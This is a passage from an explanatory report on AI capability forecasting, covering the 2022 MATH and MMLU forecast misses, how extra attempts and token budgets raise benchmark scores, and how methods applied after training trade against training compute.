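The evidence mostly suggests that the training did more than bring out mathematics PaLM already knew. Training the largest model took 29 days on a large cluster of Google's chips, far more computation than light fine-tuning uses. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tried lighter training, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter PaLM on MATH's own training problems. Its score rose from 1.5% to 5.6% at best, about a third of the gain from the full training. Most of the remaining gain probably came from new learning, at least for the smallest model, although a better fine-tuning method might have recovered more of it.

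Memorised answers don't seem to explain the gain either. The team took 100 problems that the 62-billion-parameter Minerva had answered correctly with the largest majorities and searched for them in the mathematical web pages it had trained on, but found none. Changing the wording or numbers in 20 other problems didn't clearly lower its accuracy.

### What did the steps contribute?

None of these figures isolates the effect of writing out the steps, because every model in the comparison had the same step-by-step prompt. For the original PaLM, writing out the steps can't have added more than 8.8 points, since that was its whole score. It may have added much more for Minerva, which had trained on a lot of written-out mathematics. Some of the 24.8 points credited to training may therefore also have depended on the prompt.

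Later tests on other models give a rough idea of the effect of prompting. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, a project that tests many models under uniform conditions. *StarCoder* (2023) lists HELM's MATH scores for 16 models with and without chain-of-thought prompting. This prompting raised OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 41.0% to 43.3% and its text-davinci-003 from 39.0% to 44.9%. The other 14 models were all much weaker, and nine of them did worse with chain-of-thought prompting. J1-Jumbo, which is about the size of GPT-3, fell from 8.9% to 3.3%.

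HELM's test conditions differed from those for Minerva, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. But the differences within HELM fit the 2021 finding that writing out steps lowered accuracy on MATH, and they suggest that a model had to be fairly good at mathematics before the steps helped.

### A public model that nobody had tested

Google hadn't released PaLM or Minerva, so no outsider could have produced the 50.3%. But Lewkowycz and colleagues also gave their prompt to davinci-002, then OpenAI's latest publicly available language model. It scored 19.1% with one answer per problem, which is 6.4 points above the forecast and almost three times the published record.

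Nobody had published that score. The closest earlier result came from a team that tested davinci-002 on 90 MATH problems with reformatted questions, so it is hard to compare with a score on the whole test.

Majority voting would probably have raised the score further. If it had multiplied the score by as much as it did for Minerva, 19.1% would have become between 29% and 34%, enough to account for about half of the forecasters' 37.6-point miss. This estimate comes from a different family of models and could be several points off. Wang and colleagues had described majority voting in March 2022, so outsiders had about three months to try it before the forecast resolved.

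Gaps like this were common. Liang and colleagues found that, before HELM, published results for the average model covered only 17.9% of the project's core tests. When they filled in the rest, text-davinci-002 set a new record on NarrativeQA, which tests how well models answer questions about stories. Both the model and the test had already been available to the public.

The davinci-002 result is weaker evidence of what forecasters could have known, because OpenAI released the model in 2022, after the contest had closed. Forecasters would have had to predict a better model as well as a better prompt.

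### One day earlier

The Minerva result came out on June 30, 2022, the day the forecast resolved. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence.

If the question had closed on June 29, the outcome would have been 6.9%, which Lewkowycz and colleagues still listed as the published record. PaLM's 8.8% and davinci-002's 19.1% wouldn't have counted because they appeared in the same paper as Minerva. Researchers had also used Codex to write programs that solved MATH problems, but those programs often relied on outside mathematical software, and the test's designers had assumed nobody would use a calculator.

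A record can't fall, so 6.9% was the lowest possible outcome. If the record had stayed there, the forecasters would have been 5.8 points too optimistic instead of 37.6 points too pessimistic. Someone who gave a 5% chance that the best score would exceed 20% would have received a Brier score of 0.0025, close to perfect, if the deadline had been June 29. With the actual deadline, they would have received 0.9025, close to the worst possible.

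The 2022 result alone is therefore a poor measure of the forecasters' skill. But an earlier deadline would only have delayed the surprise, because their forecast for June 2023 was 21%.

### The MMLU record had no steps

MMLU is a useful comparison because forecasters were wrong there too, and step-by-step prompting was not the cause. Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, held the record. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that it scored 67.6% with five solved questions in the prompt and without writing out any working.

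Chinchilla's advantage came from using training compute better. DeepMind trained it with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier and much larger model, but on four times as much data. Gopher had scored 60.0% with the same kind of prompt, so it had already passed the 57.1% forecast. Chinchilla also passed the 63.4% that forecasters expected for June 2023. It did worse than Gopher in only four of the 57 subjects, two of which were college mathematics and formal logic.

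Steps alone would probably not have raised the record. In *UL2* (2022), all four models in a comparison scored lower on MMLU with steps than without. The largest, a version of PaLM trained to follow instructions, scored 70.9% with steps and 73.5% without.

Combining step-by-step answers with voting was more promising. On MMLU's science and mathematics subjects, the largest Minerva scored 63.9% when it answered directly and 75.0% with a vote over 16 step-by-step answers. Steinhardt estimated that combining Minerva's and Chinchilla's strengths would give 74.2% on the whole test. The methods of mid-2022 could therefore do better on MMLU than the record, which had already beaten the forecast by ten points.

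### How much was hidden?

If hidden capability means something that models could already do in September 2021, it explains very little of the MATH miss. GPT-3 scored 5.2% at the time, and a model of similar size did worse on HELM when it wrote out the steps. MATH was too hard for those models. The easier problems in GSM8K and MultiArith left more room for a prompt to help.

By June 2022, the published record understated what public models could do by much more than before. The record was still 6.9%, but a public model could score 19.1% with the right prompt and perhaps 30% with a vote among its answers. Part of that ability came from the new model, however, and the record that replaced 6.9% also required training that no outsider could have done on PaLM. Forecasters' miss on MMLU is further evidence that they underestimated ordinary improvements in the models.

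Suppose a forecaster in September 2021 had known about step-by-step prompting and majority voting, but nothing about future training. That knowledge would have justified a forecast only slightly above 12.7% for a model like PaLM and around 30% for a model like davinci-002. To expect 50%, the forecaster would also have had to guess that a lab would spend a month training one of the world's largest models on mathematics.

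## How far can more attempts and more thinking raise a fixed model's score?

More attempts and more thinking can add tens of points to a fixed model's score on some tests and almost nothing on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models ten times the usual number of tokens on research-level mathematics, and their scores rose by about 12 percentage points. On medical questions, more than 600 times the usual number added less than half a point.

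Evaluators can use extra inference compute in parallel, on many independent attempts at the same question, or in series, on one longer attempt in which the model reasons, uses tools and revises its work. Parallel attempts help only if something can pick out the right one, and a longer attempt helps only if the model can notice and recover from its mistakes.

### Many attempts at one question

Suppose a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

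pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is 10%, ten attempts succeed at least once 65% of the time, and 50 attempts 99.5% of the time.

A benchmark's average rises much more slowly, because p varies between questions. Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions with p of 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05%. The table compares it with a test that has the same one-attempt average but whose questions are all equally hard.

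| Attempts per question | Mixed difficulty | Equal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 14% |
| 10 | 36% | 78% |
| 100 | 61% | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 85% | almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 99.8% | almost 100% |

On the mixed test, the first ten attempts solve nearly all the easiest questions, and each further tenfold increase mostly solves the next group.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found this kind of gradual rise on real tests with up to 10,000 samples per question. They called a test's average pass@k its "coverage". The coverage of Pythia-160M, a tiny model, rose from 0.27% to 57% on problems from MATH, though some of that rise was probably luck. In competitive programming, where lucky guesses are rarer, Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% to 7.1%, and no Pythia model solved any problem in 10,000 attempts.

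To estimate pass@k for a question from N samples, of which c are right, they used

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k samples that contain no right answer. With one right answer in ten samples, pass@5 comes out at 50%. Putting the observed 10% into the simpler formula gives 41%, and that shortcut is too low on average.

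Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain the shape of the average curve. Suppose the density of questions with success rate p is about A·pᵇ⁻¹ when p is close to zero, for some constants A and b. For large k, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ, so the share of questions still unsolved is about

∫ A·pᵇ⁻¹e⁻ᵏᵖ dp = A·Γ(b)·k⁻ᵇ,

where Γ(b) is a number that depends only on b. If b is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many attempts. On 128 MATH problems, the Pythia models' results matched this account. The shortfall on each single problem shrank exponentially with more attempts, while the shortfall of the average followed the slower power law.

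This lets forecasters estimate results for large numbers of attempts without using much compute. They can make a modest number of attempts at each question, fit a distribution to the success rates, and calculate pass@k for a much larger k. On artificial data, Schaeffer and colleagues found that this method was as accurate as extending the average curve, which took 100 to 10,000 times as much compute. However, the method forecasts coverage, and high coverage doesn't guarantee a high score.

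### Picking out the right answer

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage on MATH, the share of problems it solved at least once, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples per problem to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tested three ways to choose one answer per problem without seeing the answer key: a majority vote, a reward model (a second model trained to score solutions), and a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Over the same range of samples, the most that any of them improved accuracy was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

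A vote can't find a right answer that appears only once in 100 samples. Wu and colleagues prove that a vote weighted by scores also levels off at a fixed limit, though the limit is higher if the scores tend to favour right answers. A better checker might do more. Brown's team read 105 of Llama's GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, and over 90% had sound reasoning, which a checker could look for.

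Software can come with tests that check whether an attempt works. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports and feature requests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. But the same tests picked out the successful attempts and graded them, so the 56% is coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved. For 11.3% of the problems, the tests could also give different results on the same code.

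Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect of imperfect tests. They had models write at least 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, then ran the solutions that passed its original tests through a much larger set of tests. In one problem, the code had to return only the positive numbers in a list. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so a solution that also turned decimals into whole numbers passed them.

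More attempts can't fix this. If a model writes correct code with probability p and incorrect code that passes the tests with probability q, then sampling until something passes gives correct code with probability

p / (p + q),

however large the budget. With p at 30% and q at 10%, the ceiling is 75%. A stronger model that is right 80% of the time on its first attempt would stay ahead for good. Stroebl and colleagues found that weaker models also had a larger share of false passes, which lowered their ceilings further.

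If wrong code does harm, extra attempts can make the overall result worse. A few attempts are enough to solve the easy problems, so later attempts go to the hard ones. Suppose that on the hard problems a model writes correct code 1% of the time and wrong code that passes the tests 4% of the time. Four out of five accepted solutions will be wrong, so it would be better to stop. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in their main comparison, even if computation was free. When wrong solutions did less harm, the best number was much higher for some models.

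Formal mathematics doesn't have this problem, because a proof checker rejects wrong proofs. A forecaster can therefore treat coverage as a reachable score for formal proofs, but should discount it for code with limited tests and largely ignore it for questions with no checker.

### One longer attempt

Independent attempts repeat the same mistakes, but in a longer attempt the model can respond to what went wrong. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared the two on 15 hard programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens per task, best-of-N sampling solved 80.0% and revising code after feedback solved 57.8%. With 5,000 tokens, sampling solved 77.8% and revising after feedback solved 93.3%. Reasoning for longer without feedback solved 73.3% at that budget, so the feedback seems to have mattered more than the length. Each task is worth almost seven points, so only the large differences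 are informative.

Very long attempts have diminishing returns too. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) ran four agent systems (models that act in many steps, using tools) on four benchmarks with budgets of 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It compared each system's results at different budgets using Elo ratings, the scale used in chess. Independent sampling gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because a group of samples ten times as large is ten times as likely to contain the best one, and odds of ten to one correspond to 400 Elo points. The agents kept improving, but at the largest budgets they all gained more slowly than independent sampling would.

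### Seven tests with larger budgets

McFadyen's team, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), ran its main experiment on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI. The five tests were

- TerminalBench, with 86 tasks at a computer's command line;
- SWE-Bench Pro, with 100 changes to real software;
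- FrontierMath, with 12 advanced mathematics problems;
- Humanity's Last Exam, with 100 expert questions;
- HealthBench, with 100 hard medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria.

The team also reused AISI's results on two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to 12 models. The first test is a set of 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the model must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a system. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network.

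Each attempt had a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens on the main tests, 50 million on the capture-the-flag tasks and 100 million on The Last Ones. When an attempt exceeded a model's context window, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. On the main tests, a model could submit up to 999 answers, but the software stopped it if it kept repeating the same answer. In one condition, the model received feedback on whether each answer was right (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned). In the other, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. Each model made five attempts at every task in each condition.

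The table shows the average gain from the top of the usual budget range to the study's limit, in points.

| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Limit in the study | Gain, told if correct | Gain, not told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.9 | 11.4 |
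| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 15.5 | 8.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The software gains look small because some evaluators already allow very large budgets on those tests. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that raising the budget to 10 million improved performance on the two software tests by about 25%. So whether a published software score is too low depends on which end of the usual range the evaluator chose, but McFadyen's team found no token budget in 42 of the 61 sources it checked for all seven tests.

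On HealthBench, all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code, and a model can't test medical advice that way. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may have lacked the knowledge, or that the grader or surrounding software may have hidden an improvement.

Newer models generally did more with large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. Across the tests, newer models solved harder tasks and, except on HealthBench, solved them more consistently. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of the six tests in this analysis. A low fixed budget can therefore understate a new model's ability more than an old one's, making progress look slower than it is.

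The team also compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each had a tenth of the tokens, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. Splitting the tokens raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 41.7% to 60.6%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. For GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, it lowered the FrontierMath score. Ten short attempts help little on problems that need a long chain of work, especially when the model is good enough to finish that work in one long attempt.

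### Credit for any right answer

These results favor the models because an attempt got full credit as soon as it included a right answer, even if the model didn't know the answer was right and later replaced it. A curve drawn this way can't fall, so it can't show when longer work makes answers worse. When McFadyen's team counted only the first or the last answer in the condition without feedback, success rates dropped on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models found good answers and then abandoned them, and there was no drop on SWE-Bench Pro.

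Telling the model whether its answer is right can also inflate the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Someone asking a new expert question has no answer key, so the smaller gain is a better guide to ordinary use. Feedback is more realistic in programming and hacking, where running the code or the attack often shows whether it worked.

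Extra attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If it accepts a wrong answer with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k wrong answers is 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ, the same formula as for pass@k. On Humanity's Last Exam, the team checked the grader against two stronger models and found one false acceptance among 2,186 wrong answers. At that rate, false acceptances over ten attempts would add at most about half a point to the score, far less than the 19-point gain from splitting the budget.

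The grader for HealthBench was much noisier. McFadyen and colleagues argue that its errors cancel out because they go in both directions. That holds for an average score but not for the best of ten, which favours answers that the grader happened to overrate. The 28-point gain from splitting the budget on HealthBench is therefore probably an overestimate.

With only 12 FrontierMath problems, each one is worth more than eight percentage points. The problems are also public, so the newer models may have trained on some of them.

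On some tasks, some models become less accurate the longer they think. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that models kept their accuracy on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer. The researchers then built five kinds of task to look for conditions that would lower accuracy, and found that it fell for some models. Because they designed the tasks for this purpose, the results don't show how often longer thinking lowers accuracy.

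### Two hours or fourteen?

Percentage scores are hard to use for tracking progress over several years because models reach the top of each test. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring ability by how long tasks take people. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It doesn't measure how long the model takes.

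To estimate it, evaluators time people on a range of tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve such as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t = h. An 80% horizon is shorter. If β is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simpler pattern, in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task. The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% one.

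Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes, and that models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

How much more ability a model needs to multiply its time horizon by ten depends on where it starts. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

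A horizon also depends on the token budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. That figure applies only with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and to cyber tasks like those in AISI's set. When AISI later raised the budget to 50 million tokens, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. With the larger budget, the fitted trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper.

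The 14-hour figure is uncertain because it extends the curve beyond the data. The longest task in the set takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI had earlier reported that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. Another recent model's rise from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours is easier to trust because it lies within the range of the tasks.

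### The longest tasks run out first

A fixed token budget affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, by any agent, and compared its token count with the time a human needs for the task. The tokens needed grew roughly as human time to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needed about five to ten times as many tokens.

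Suppose a one-hour task needs 1 million tokens and the requirement grows in proportion to task length. A limit of 2.5 million tokens doesn't affect the one-hour task, but a ten-hour task gets only a quarter of what it needs and fails however able the model is. That failure then counts as a lack of ability when the curve is fitted, which shortens the estimated horizon. In practice, no model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

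The token budget can't have been the only limit, though. If it had been, 20 times as many tokens would have let agents finish tasks at least 20 times as long, but the estimated horizon rose only about sevenfold. Some of the remaining failures probably came from the models themselves, and the tasks in the set may also be too short to show the full rise.

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. A run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. One attempt was therefore affordable, but a full evaluation costs more because it needs many tasks and repeated runs.

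The choice of budget matters even more for a forecast than for a single score, because an error in the trend compounds. In February 2026, AISI estimated that cyber horizons were doubling every 4.7 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, which would multiply them by about 6 in a year. A trend 60% steeper would multiply them by about 17.

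## What do forecasts based on training compute leave out?

Forecasts based on training compute leave out most of what people do with a model after its original training, such as writing better prompts, sampling more answers or letting it work for longer. They treat a model's score as depending mainly on the computation used to train it, but PaLM's score on GSM8K tripled in 2022 with no further training.

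To make such a forecast, a forecaster plots benchmark scores against training compute, fits a curve, and finds how much compute the curve needs to reach some threshold. The growth trend in training compute then turns that amount into a date. If the largest models now use C₀, the threshold needs C*, and compute grows by a factor of g each year, the wait in years is

log(C*/C₀) / log g.

Forecasts based on training compute can leave out gains from better prompting. In 2022, the 540-billion-parameter PaLM scored 17.9% on GSM8K with answer-only prompts and 56.9% with step-by-step prompts. A forecaster who had only the answer-only scores would have predicted a long wait for a model to reach 50%. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 9.6% with those prompts. Both versions trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about 8.7 times as much compute. A straight line through the two scores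 rises 8.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute and reaches 50% at roughly 4,000 times the larger model's compute. Toby Ord cites an estimate in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that training compute was growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate the wait would be about five years.

A line through two points is a crude forecast, and PaLM's scores were rising faster at larger sizes. But even a much better curve, if fitted to answer-only scores, would not have accounted for the effect of a new prompt.

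### Three forecasts from compute

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report estimates how much training compute a transformative AI system would need, using quantities such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime rather than benchmarks. It then projects when somebody could afford that much compute. The model accounts for better algorithms by lowering the training compute required, but it has no separate term for methods applied after training.

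Epoch AI's Direct Approach, from 2023, uses scaling laws, which are formulas relating training compute to how well a model predicts text, to estimate the compute at which a model's writing would be indistinguishable from a person's over a long passage. The result is a rough upper bound, because there may be ways to reach the same abilities with less compute. These could include methods applied after training, but the approach doesn't estimate how much compute they would save.

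David Owen's 2024 paper on the predictability of benchmark scores is closest to the PaLM example. Owen fitted scores to training compute and tested how well the curves extrapolated. When extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, the curves were off by an average of about 6 points for BIG-Bench Hard as a whole and about 18 points for individual BIG-Bench tasks. This kind of forecast reflects prompting methods only through the scores used to fit the curve, so it can't account for a method that appears later.

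Davidson and colleagues observed in 2023 that little forecasting research had covered such methods. They proposed expressing the methods' benefits in units of training compute, so that forecasters could add those benefits to their existing models.

### Compute-equivalent gain

The measure takes four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the method.
2. Measure the performance, p*, of a model trained with the same compute C when it uses the method.
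3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to reach p*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

The result is the compute-equivalent gain. Ideally, every model in the comparison makes the best possible use of its training compute.

On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored 29.9% with worked steps, and the 540-billion-parameter version scored 17.9% without them. The larger model was trained with 8.7 times as much compute, so worked steps helped the smaller model more than an 8.7-fold increase in training compute would have. Davidson and colleagues round this figure to 9.

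The same calculation gives very different results on other tests. The table uses percentage scores from Wei and colleagues. SVAMP and ASDiv are two more sets of school word problems. Where the smaller model's score with steps fell between the two answer-only scores, the gain is estimated by linear interpolation between them.

| Test | 62 billion, answers only | 62 billion, steps | 540 billion, answers only | Gain |
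|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 9.6 | 29.9 | 17.9 | more than 8.7 |
| MAWPS | 61.8 | 80.3 | 79.2 | more than 8.7 |
| ASDiv | 58.7 | 61.9 | 72.1 | about 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 65.4 | 68.1 | 78.1 | about 1.6 |
| SVAMP | 48.2 | 46.7 | 69.4 | less than 1 |

Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate in an appendix, using later models with 52 and 175 billion parameters. On seven of eight datasets, the gain from step-by-step prompting was only 1.2 to 2. On the eighth, AQuA, the larger model did worse than the smaller one when neither used step-by-step prompting, so the calculation gave no meaningful result.

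They say the figures are lower because most of the datasets involved little mathematics and because the newer models had probably trained on more text for their size. The largest PaLM had trained on too little text, so its extra compute raised its score less than it should have, which made the prompt look better by comparison. The appendix therefore doesn't overturn the GSM8K result, but it shows that a gain of 9 is a poor default for other tasks.

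The gain also depends on model size. Worked steps lowered the 8-billion-parameter PaLM's score on GSM8K, so its gain was below 1. For the largest PaLM, the straight line from the earlier example would give a gain of about 26,000, mostly because the answer-only score rose so slowly with compute. Davidson and colleagues had the same problem with Minerva, where their straight-line fit gave a gain of 1.2 million on MATH from its extra training and majority voting combined. They described some of these estimates as implausibly high.

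The table below lists some of the many other methods in their summary, with each method's running cost as a multiple of the cost without it.

| Method | Gain on a favourable test | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompting | more than 9 | 10 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | more than 26 | 5 to 50 |
| Fine-tuning to use tools such as a calculator | more than 20 | 1 |
| A second model choosing the best of 100 answers | more than 26 | 200 |
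| An agent that searches over possible programs | more than 10 | 80 |

These gains depend on the task. The model trained to use tools improved at arithmetic and factual questions but showed no significant gain in translation, even though a translator was one of its tools. Researchers may also choose tests on which their methods do well. Gains from several methods probably don't multiply, because the methods may fix some of the same errors.

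A gain of G brings a forecast date forward by log G / log g years, where g is the factor by which training compute grows each year. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a gain of 8.7 brings the date forward by about 16 months, and gains of 1.2 to 2 bring it forward by between six weeks and five months. Some of these methods also need far more inference compute, which the gain doesn't include.

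### What does a tenfold saving in training cost?

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured the trade-off between training and inference compute directly. Jones trained about 200 agents to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of a board. The agents used AlphaZero, an algorithm that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. On a 9 × 9 board, with the search varied from 1 to 512 positions, agents trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search to play equally well.

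Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared several techniques for trading training compute against inference compute, and Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reprints their estimates. When checking an answer takes a lot of effort, repeated sampling can replace up to a tenfold increase in training compute, but requires about 28 times as much inference compute. When checking takes little effort, as with a program that has to pass automatic tests, it can replace up to a thousandfold increase in training compute, but requires a million times as much inference compute. As a rule of thumb, they expect each technique to save about a tenfold increase in one kind of compute in exchange for somewhat more than a tenfold increase in the other.

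A more recent estimate comes from Ruiloba Portilla (2026), *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a fellowship with the technical governance team at MIRI, an AI safety organisation. It groups models by training compute and compares how many tokens the best ones in each group needed to score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science test. One group needed 111,300 tokens, while the group with a tenth as much training compute needed 1.6 million.

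The essay describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or a factor of 25. But its token counts give a factor of 14.4 (1.16 orders of magnitude), which is close to Jones's result for Hex.

Token counts are also an imperfect measure of inference compute, because larger models use more compute per token. If developers split extra training compute evenly between a larger model and more text, ten times the compute makes the model about 3.2 times larger. The smaller models would then have used only about 4.6 times as much inference compute as the larger ones, despite generating 14.4 times as many tokens. The groups also mix models with different designs and release dates, so the true rate at which inference compute substitutes for training compute could differ considerably from either figure.

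*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) avoids the problem with tokens by counting operations. A model with N parameters needs about 6ND operations to train on D tokens and about 2NG to generate G tokens. Making it M times larger multiplies both amounts by M. A lab that keeps the smaller model can spend the same total by multiplying its inference compute by

M + 3(D/G)(M − 1).

The paper compared a small model with one about 14 times larger. If the small model would normally generate 0.16 tokens for every token it trained on, it can use about 258 times as much inference compute before its total compute, including training, matches the larger model's. If it would normally generate 22 tokens for every training token, the multiple falls to about 16, because the larger model's extra training compute is small compared with the compute needed to run it.

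With the same total compute, extra inference generally gave better results than a larger model on easy and medium questions, or when the model would get little use, and the reverse was generally true for hard questions or heavy use. A benchmark run is light use, so it can justify far more inference per question than a product with millions of users. A forecast of the best benchmark score therefore needs to allow for more inference than a forecast of what ordinary users will get.

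### Why the trade runs out

More training can't reduce inference compute below some minimum. In Jones's experiment, that minimum was a search that looked at a single position. A language model has to generate at least the tokens of its answer.

Extra inference compute eventually stops helping, as it did with majority voting and, on some tests, with larger token budgets. Epoch AI estimates that trading training compute for inference compute is useful over a few orders of magnitude in many cases.

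On a plot of training compute against inference compute, the points that give the same score form a roughly L-shaped curve. Near the corner, a little more of one kind of compute can replace some of the other, but along either arm, even a huge increase in one kind replaces almost none of the other.

The position of the corner depends on the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one had about nine times as much training compute and scored higher at every inference budget. It also gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, a test of agents.

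The range can also be much wider than usual. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), a model with 1 billion parameters beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500 when the smaller model used extra inference well. The best way to use it depended heavily on the model, the difficulty of the problem and the second model that scored the reasoning steps. Extra inference may not make up for model size in the same way on a test without a good checker.

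### From a line to a surface

A forecaster can repair the original method by fitting scores to both kinds of compute, which gives a surface instead of a line. A simple version is

S = f(log₁₀T + a × min(log₁₀(I/I₀), s)),

where T is training compute, I is inference compute per task, and I₀ is the inference compute behind the original scores. The number a is the exchange rate, and s is the number of tenfold increases in inference that help before scores level off. The function f is the curve the forecaster would have fitted to training compute alone.

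Suppose training compute T grows fivefold a year and inference compute I grows tenfold, with a = 0.7 and s = 1.5. For the first 18 months, models improve as if training compute were growing 25-fold a year. After that, extra inference compute stops helping and progress returns to its old rate, but models stay about 18 months ahead of the original forecast.

A forecaster who ignored inference would be 18 months late. One who fitted a line to scores from the fast period would predict too much progress afterwards. In practice, new methods may keep increasing s, so forecasters also have to judge how long that will continue.

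*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) fits a more detailed surface, with separate axes for model size, training tokens and the number of samples per question. On eight tasks, it finds that a developer who plans to draw many samples should train a much smaller model on much more text than the usual scaling laws recommend. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ in how many samples the developer can draw with a given amount of inference compute. However, the accuracy version of the surface predicts pass@k, not the score for a single submitted answer.

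The forecaster also has to predict where on the surface developers will be. Epoch AI argues that developers should use similar amounts of compute for training and inference. Suppose a lab uses 1 unit for training and 100 for inference, and training with ten times as much compute would let it cut inference to a tenth. Making that change would lower the total from 101 units to 20. More generally, if cutting training compute to a tenth requires multiplying inference compute by 10^α, total compute is lowest when training gets a share α/(1 + α). With Jones's exchange rate, α is about 1.18 and the share is 54%.

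A lab's total inference capacity across all its users is a poor guide to how much inference a single benchmark attempt will use, but it does indicate how fast the limit is rising. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reported that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing capacity. A forecaster who projected inference from chip sales alone would have underestimated its growth.

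### Boundaries that moved only in mathematics

Methods applied after training would matter less to forecasters if the best score for a given amount of training compute stayed about the same over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of downloadable models and six benchmarks. Most of the models had been trained further after their original run, through methods such as instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

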